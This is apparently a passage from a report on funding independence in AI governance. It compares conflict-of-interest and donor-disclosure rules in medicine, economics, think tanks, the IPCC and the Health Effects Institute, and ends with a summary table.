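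## How do the rules compare with those of other fields?

Most safeguards in AI governance rely on people to honestly report their own finances. Medicine relies on this less than most fields, because US law requires companies to report what they pay doctors.

### Medicine: two records of the same payment

Many medical journals use a disclosure form that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors introduced in 2009. Each author reports all support for the paper, with no time limit, and other ties from the past 36 months, such as grants, consulting and lecture fees, travel, patents, shares and unpaid board seats.

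An author can still leave something out, but since 2013, makers of drugs and medical devices have also had to record their payments to American doctors and teaching hospitals, including meals worth little more than $10. The companies send these records to a federal agency each year, and doctors get 45 days to dispute them. The agency publishes the records by the following June in a database called Open Payments, where anyone can search for a doctor's name. Companies that knowingly hide payments can be fined more than $1 million a year.

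In September 2018, the New York Times and ProPublica compared the database with the papers of José Baselga, chief medical officer of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Companies had reported paying him nearly $3.5 million since 2013, and he had failed to disclose industry ties in dozens of articles. He called the omissions unintentional and resigned within a week. The database leaves out doctors abroad and most researchers who don't treat patients, but it allowed reporters to find Baselga's omissions without a leak.

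A similar law for AI companies would have revealed OpenAI's payment to Epoch AI for the FrontierMath benchmark. On the medical timetable, a payment made in 2024 would have become public only in June 2025, about five months after a contractor's complaint exposed the arrangement. The law would also make public the fees missing from Epoch's client list. It would not cover gifts from AI company employees or grants from foundations whose donors own AI shares.

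Universities that receive US public health research grants must review researchers' financial interests, generally those above $5,000, and can lose funding if they don't. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) requires researchers to disclose interests so that the university can decide whether to manage or eliminate a conflict. An AI professor at MIT therefore has to answer to someone outside the project, while a think tank fellow doing the same work may not have to.

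Medicine has no general cap on the share of an organization's funding that one funder can provide, but it sometimes limits the participation of people with conflicts of interest. In 2011, the US Institute of Medicine recommended that experts with conflicts make up only a minority of any panel writing treatment guidelines.

Some medical journals also refuse to consider tobacco-funded research. *PLOS Medicine* adopted this policy in 2010 and the *BMJ* in 2013. Opponents of these bans argued that editors should judge a paper on its methods. Abdalla and Abdalla endorse a similar approach for AI, called "sequestration", which means ending or severely cutting ties between industry and researchers instead of only disclosing them.

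A ban by journals on industry-funded papers is more powerful than a single think tank's ban on industry money, because it makes the money less useful to every researcher in the field. Such a ban is easier in tobacco research than in AI, because lung cancer researchers can do without a cigarette company's help, while AI evaluators often need access to a company's models. An AI conference that refused every paper with company support, including free credits, would lose a lot of good safety research.

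### Economics: a rule that came after the crash

Economists got their main disclosure rule only after the 2008 financial crisis. Jessica Carrick-Hagenbarth and Gerald Epstein studied 19 academic financial economists who belonged to two groups proposing financial reforms. Most had private ties to financial firms, such as directorships or consulting work, and usually didn't mention them in their papers or media appearances. The study was too small to show whether these ties changed anyone's advice.

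An early version came out in 2010, the same year as *Inside Job*, a documentary that embarrassed several prominent economists over their paid work. Nearly 300 economists then signed a letter asking the American Economic Association for an ethics code, and in January 2012 the association adopted a disclosure policy for its journals.

Under the policy, authors must name everyone who funded the paper. They must also disclose any interested party that has paid them at least $10,000 in the past three years, and any relevant positions they hold, paid or not. The policy also covers the ties of partners and close relatives. Finally, authors must state whether anyone had the right to review the paper before its release, a requirement missing even from FAccT's detailed 2023 form.

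Economics has no equivalent of Open Payments, so an editor can't easily check what a bank paid a professor. The association urges economists to make the same disclosures in newspaper columns, interviews and testimony, but doesn't require it. This is a large gap for AI policy because legislators may read an economist's forecast of job losses in an op-ed long before a journal publishes it.

### Foreign policy think tanks: donors, witnesses and stars

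In September 2014, the New York Times reported that foreign governments had given at least $92 million to American research organizations over about four years. Norway had paid the Center for Global Development partly to press Washington for more foreign aid. A former visiting fellow at Brookings' center in Qatar said he had been told not to criticize the Qatari government in his papers. Think tanks in the story denied that donors controlled their work.

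A few months later, the House of Representatives changed its rules to make witnesses from outside government disclose money from foreign governments related to the hearing. They already had to disclose federal grants and contracts. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, says that many witnesses ignore the disclosure forms or fill them in badly, and that a witness can avoid the question by testifying in a personal capacity. The Senate has no such form.

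The bigger weakness for AI governance is that the rule generally doesn't cover company or foundation grants. A witness whose think tank got $1 million from OpenAI could answer the funding questions honestly without mentioning the grant.

Transparify, a small nonprofit, used ratings to encourage disclosure that the law doesn't require. It gave think tanks up to five stars for disclosing their donors. In its first assessment in 2013, it rated 25 of 169 think tanks as transparent, meaning four or five stars. Transparify's *How Transparent are Think Tanks about Who Funds Them 2015?* (2015) reports that the number rose to 35 by early 2014 and 49 a year later.

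The ratings probably helped, since a low published score is embarrassing and a donor page is easy to fix. But Transparify had no comparison group, and the Times investigation came out during the same period. Election Law Blog quotes an earlier Times article that gave the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Hudson Institute one star each in 2014. The Quincy Institute now rates both at four, on a different scale. Transparify also gave a zero to the Open Society Foundations, which had paid for the study.

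Transparify last updated its ratings in 2018. The Quincy Institute started its Think Tank Funding Tracker in 2025, and its scores work as follows:

- one star for a public donor list
- one star if the list has no anonymous donors of $10,000 or more
- one star for updating the list every year
- two stars for exact amounts, or one for at least four ranges

The Quincy Institute's Think Tank Funding Tracker first covered 50 American think tanks, 18 of which (36%) disclosed no donors. The institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) puts the share at about 40% of the 75 it now covers. This doesn't mean that disclosure got worse, because the group of think tanks changed. In a survey described in On Think Tanks' *Do US think tanks have a financial disclosure problem?* (2025), 35% of the North American think tanks that responded disclosed their funding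 sources, compared with 67% in Asia. Responsible Statecraft's *US think tanks are the world's least transparent* reports that the Center for American Progress, a large center-left think tank, had just announced that it would stop disclosing its donors.

The Quincy Institute has its own interest in the subject. In the same press release, it suggests that donors' money might explain think tanks' support for war with Iran, although it had said in its earlier brief that its data didn't imply causation. It also gave itself four stars, but its criteria are public, so readers can check the rating.

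### How AI governance groups would score

The Think Tank Funding Tracker names no specialist AI governance group in its description of its methods, but it does score some general think tanks that work on AI. CSIS and the Center for a New American Security each have four stars, while the American Enterprise Institute has zero. The institute received one of OpenAI's 14 policy grants, and readers know this because OpenAI announced the grant.

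The tracker's questions give rough scores for specialist groups. Epoch AI would get at least three stars for its list and exact amounts, and up to five if it met the other two conditions. CSET would get two for its list and donation ranges, plus a third if it updates the list every year, but it would lose a star for an anonymous donor in the $15,000 to $199,999 range. METR would get one or two, because it gives no amounts and leaves some donors unnamed.

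METR would therefore rank below Epoch, which sells work to AI companies, even though METR refuses gifts from those companies' employees. The stars measure openness rather than independence, so the Berggruen Institute, which has a single donor, earned a high score from the Quincy Institute for disclosing that fact. The tracker also adds up money only from governments and defense contractors, so readers would need another source to find out how much Google or Coefficient Giving had paid.

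Foreign policy think tanks also show why a policy of refusing certain donors needs a published donor list. The Heritage Foundation told the Quincy Institute that it had stopped taking defense industry money, but it publishes no list of corporate donors, so outsiders can't confirm this. RAND, which does a lot of AI research, refuses money from firms whose primary business is supplying the US Defense Department. *How We're Funded* says RAND publishes its funders, so readers can check. The word "primary" matters here too, because a technology company could sell AI to the military and still fall outside the rule.

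Secrecy can hide how much an organization depends on one donor. Leaked documents showed that the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London defense think tank, had agreed with Bahrain to keep most of Bahrain's donations secret. According to LSE (2017), the donations may have made up nearly half of the institute's funding. The institute said that it accepted no money that might impinge on its independence. Several AI governance organizations now make similar statements.

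### Climate science: conflicts and opinions

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. An outside review had recommended one the year before, after critics found an error about Himalayan glaciers in an IPCC report and questioned the panel chairman's business ties.

The IPCC's policy applies to its leaders, its main authors and editors, and the staff who support them. They declare their professional and financial interests before they start and report any changes. IPCC officials review the declarations. Anyone whose conflict can't be resolved must normally leave the role. The IPCC can make an exception for an author with unique expertise if it can manage the conflict, but it must disclose that conflict publicly.

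The IPCC distinguishes a conflict of interest from a strong opinion. A scientist who believes governments should phase out coal, and gains nothing personally from that view, doesn't have a conflict. AI governance could use the same distinction, since many of its experts have strong opinions about catastrophic risk. Cambridge University Press's definition of competing interests treats belief and money much more alike.

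The distinction is harder to apply when someone's job depends on holding a particular opinion. In 2011, critics objected that a Greenpeace employee was a lead author of an IPCC report on renewable energy. The report's publicity had highlighted an optimistic scenario he had helped write for Greenpeace. He may well have believed in the scenario, but his employer campaigned for the policy it supported.

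The IPCC, like the UN's AI panel, keeps conflict-of-interest declarations confidential. The IPCC's rules are more developed than the panel's because they specify who reviews a declaration and what can happen next, but readers still have to trust officials inside the organization.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston studies air pollution with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle industry. In *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, Greenbaum (2022), then HEI's president, traced the institute's origin to a 1977 law that required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. The companies and the EPA distrusted each other and produced "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 they set up HEI so that they could argue about policy from the same results.

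The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors agree on HEI's board. After that, the sponsors have much less control:

1. HEI writes a research plan every five years, and sponsors can suggest priorities for it.
2. The board appoints a Research Committee without the sponsors' approval. The committee chooses studies through open competition and oversees them.
3. University scientists usually do the research, and HEI has full access to their data.
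4. A separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing the study, examines the results and writes a commentary.
5. HEI publishes the results with the commentary, whichever side they help.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) doesn't take policy positions, because its board worried that people would read later results as support for a position it had already taken. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. The directors named in its *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) include professors, a lawyer and a former state environmental official, but nobody whose listed post is at a vehicle company or the EPA. The Partnership on AI, by contrast, gives companies half the seats on its board.

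HEI has published results that its industry sponsors may not have welcomed. In February 2025, it released a study suggesting that national tailpipe rules had reduced harm to newborns. The same study found little benefit from local measures against traffic congestion, which probably disappointed supporters of those measures.

The two sponsors' payments aren't as stable as the design suggests. The table gives HEI's main income for the years ending in June.

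| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3m | $2.2m |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4m | $5.1m |
| Industry contributions | $5.3m | $5.3m |

A sponsor that can't choose the studies can still reduce their number by giving less money. The EPA's total rose, but its grants for the original air pollution program fell by almost half. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) describes an earlier grant of $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or at least $4 million a year. One low year may only reflect the timing of payments. HEI has also spent more than it received for two years running, and its net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million.

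### Checking the Six Cities study

HEI's best-known project was a check of other scientists' research. In 1993, Harvard scientists published a study that followed 8,111 adults in six American cities. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, they found that people in the most polluted city had a death rate about 26% higher than people in the cleanest. A larger study using American Cancer Society data also linked fine particles to deaths, and the EPA relied on both studies when it set new limits in 1997.

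The limits would be expensive for industry, and critics wanted the raw data. According to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*, the researchers kept participants' health records confidential, and opponents called the work "secret science". Both sides had a reasonable argument, because participants had been promised privacy and companies were being asked to spend billions of dollars based on results they couldn't check.

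Harvard agreed to give the data to a team chosen by the Health Effects Institute (HEI) and led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician in Canada. According to HEI, the team first compared a sample of the data with the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. It then tested whether other statistical methods and assumptions gave similar results.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) largely confirmed both the Six Cities study and the American Cancer Society study. Krewski's team found some errors, but correcting them barely changed the results. The team also found two things the original studies had not reported: the risk was higher among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data, sulfur dioxide seemed to explain part of the link between particles and deaths. These findings make the reanalysis more convincing, because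 they show that the team was looking for problems.

The political argument continued, but opponents could no longer say that nobody independent had seen the Six Cities data. In January 2021, the EPA adopted a rule giving less weight to studies whose data weren't available for outsiders to check, and a court threw it out within weeks.

AI evaluators could copy this part of HEI without copying the rest. For example, a second team, chosen by neither METR nor Anthropic, could confidentially examine the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report and publish only whether it supports METR's conclusions. Anthropic would have to trust a few more people with its secrets, but Harvard took a similar risk with its participants' medical records.

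### When the regulator and the companies want the same thing

HEI's joint funding works as a safeguard because its sponsors usually want different answers. The EPA would have a reason to object if a study understated the harm from exhaust, and the carmakers would if it overstated the harm. If a government and AI companies jointly funded research, they might want the same answers. The government may want its own companies to beat foreign rivals, or may use their models in its military, so it may dislike findings that would slow them down.

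HEI may soon face this problem itself. *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules* (Domonoske, 2026) reported in July that the agency wanted to scale back and postpone requirements meant to keep emissions equipment working. The EPA estimated savings of $4,130 to $6,152 per affected diesel engine, and trucking groups welcomed the plan. *HEI Sponsors* (Health Effects Institute) lists makers of trucks and truck engines, such as Cummins, PACCAR and Volvo. The manufacturers may not all agree with the trucking groups, but the EPA's position on this rule is closer to industry's than it used to be.

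HEI's separate committees and its duty to publish should protect studies that have already started, but they can't keep a topic in the next five-year plan if both main sponsors lose interest in it. HEI was still running a study of zero-emission truck rules in California at the end of 2025, so at least one result is still to come.

An AI version could reduce this risk by adding funders with other interests. Several governments could contribute, including some with no frontier AI company to protect, along with insurers or foundations. HEI already has a few sponsors beyond its main two, including Open Philanthropy. More funders would make it harder for any two to control the agenda, but they would take longer to agree on a board.

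HEI's approach suits some AI questions much better than others. HEI can measure pollution in a street without Ford's permission, and researchers can similarly use data from schools and employers to study how chatbots affect schoolchildren or how AI affects hiring. But testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent, which is also an obstacle for a common fund for evaluators. HEI's studies also take years, and a company might replace its model several times before a similar AI study came out. Groups that exist to campaign, such as Encode, couldn't adopt HEI's ban on policy positions.

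Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute partly resembles HEI. Egypt Independent describes it as an industry-backed but independent lab that will test AI products for risks to children, with a board of leaders from AI, education and health. Industry funding need not compromise the tests, but HEI's example suggests asking who else funds the lab, who chooses the tests, and whether the lab must publish results that a sponsor dislikes.

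### Philip Morris's foundation

Tobacco companies have twice funded research bodies that looked independent on paper. Abdalla and Abdalla report that lawyers, rather than scientists, usually made the funding decisions at the older one, the industry's research council. The lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive, and they funded work that might link lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

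The more recent one, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, had better rules but still won little trust. In 2017, the cigarette maker Philip Morris International promised it about $80 million a year for 12 years. Derek Yach, who founded the organization, had helped create the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, and the foundation's governing documents gave the company no control over research.

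Within weeks, the World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation and urged governments to do the same. Early in 2018, the deans of 17 American and Canadian public health schools said they would not take its money. That year, the foundation spent more on communications than on research grants. In 2023, Philip Morris made a final payment of $122.5 million to the foundation, and the two ended their agreement. The foundation later changed its name and promised to take no more tobacco money.

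Some defenders of the foundation argued that smokers would benefit from research on safer products whoever paid for it. But Philip Morris was also selling such products, so the foundation's purpose matched the company's business plan, and the company could benefit without interfering with a study. There was no second sponsor with a reason to object, and once the best-known schools had refused, the foundation had to choose from the remaining researchers.

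An AI company that created a foundation to study "responsible adoption" would be in a similar position, even with an honest board and a good contract. AI companies do not have the tobacco industry's bad reputation, so more researchers would probably accept the foundation's funding, and outsiders might take longer to notice a problem.

### The rules side by side

AI governance already has stricter rules about refusing funding than most of these fields, but very little outside enforcement. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call disclosure norms in technology research lenient. The weakest point in AI governance is that usually only the organization and its funder have the funding records.

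| Field | Refusal | Caps | Donor lists | Disclosure | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Several groups refuse AI company money | Rare, such as FAR.AI's 10% | Voluntary and uneven | Required at some conferences, mostly voluntary in think tank reports | Very little, apart from law on the EU panel |
| Medicine | Some journals refuse tobacco-funded papers | No general cap on funders, but some guideline panels limit conflicted members | Companies report payments to doctors in Open Payments | Common form at many journals | Fines for companies and possible loss of federal grants |
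| Economics | No general rule | No general rule | No public record of payments | Required by the American Economic Association's journals | Journal editors, with no payment database |
| Foreign policy think tanks | Some refuse foreign governments or defense firms | Rare | Voluntary, and about 40% of 75 tracked US groups name no donors | House witnesses report federal and foreign government money | Weak House rule, plus ratings and reporters |
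| Climate science (IPCC) | No conflicted authors, with exceptions | None on experts' funders | Mostly government funding | Confidential declarations | Officials inside the IPCC |
| Air pollution (HEI) | Accepts both regulator and industry | Aims for balance, with no fixed limit | Names sponsors and publishes total income by type | Publishes all results with a separate commentary | Sponsors can stop paying, and Congress can order reviews |
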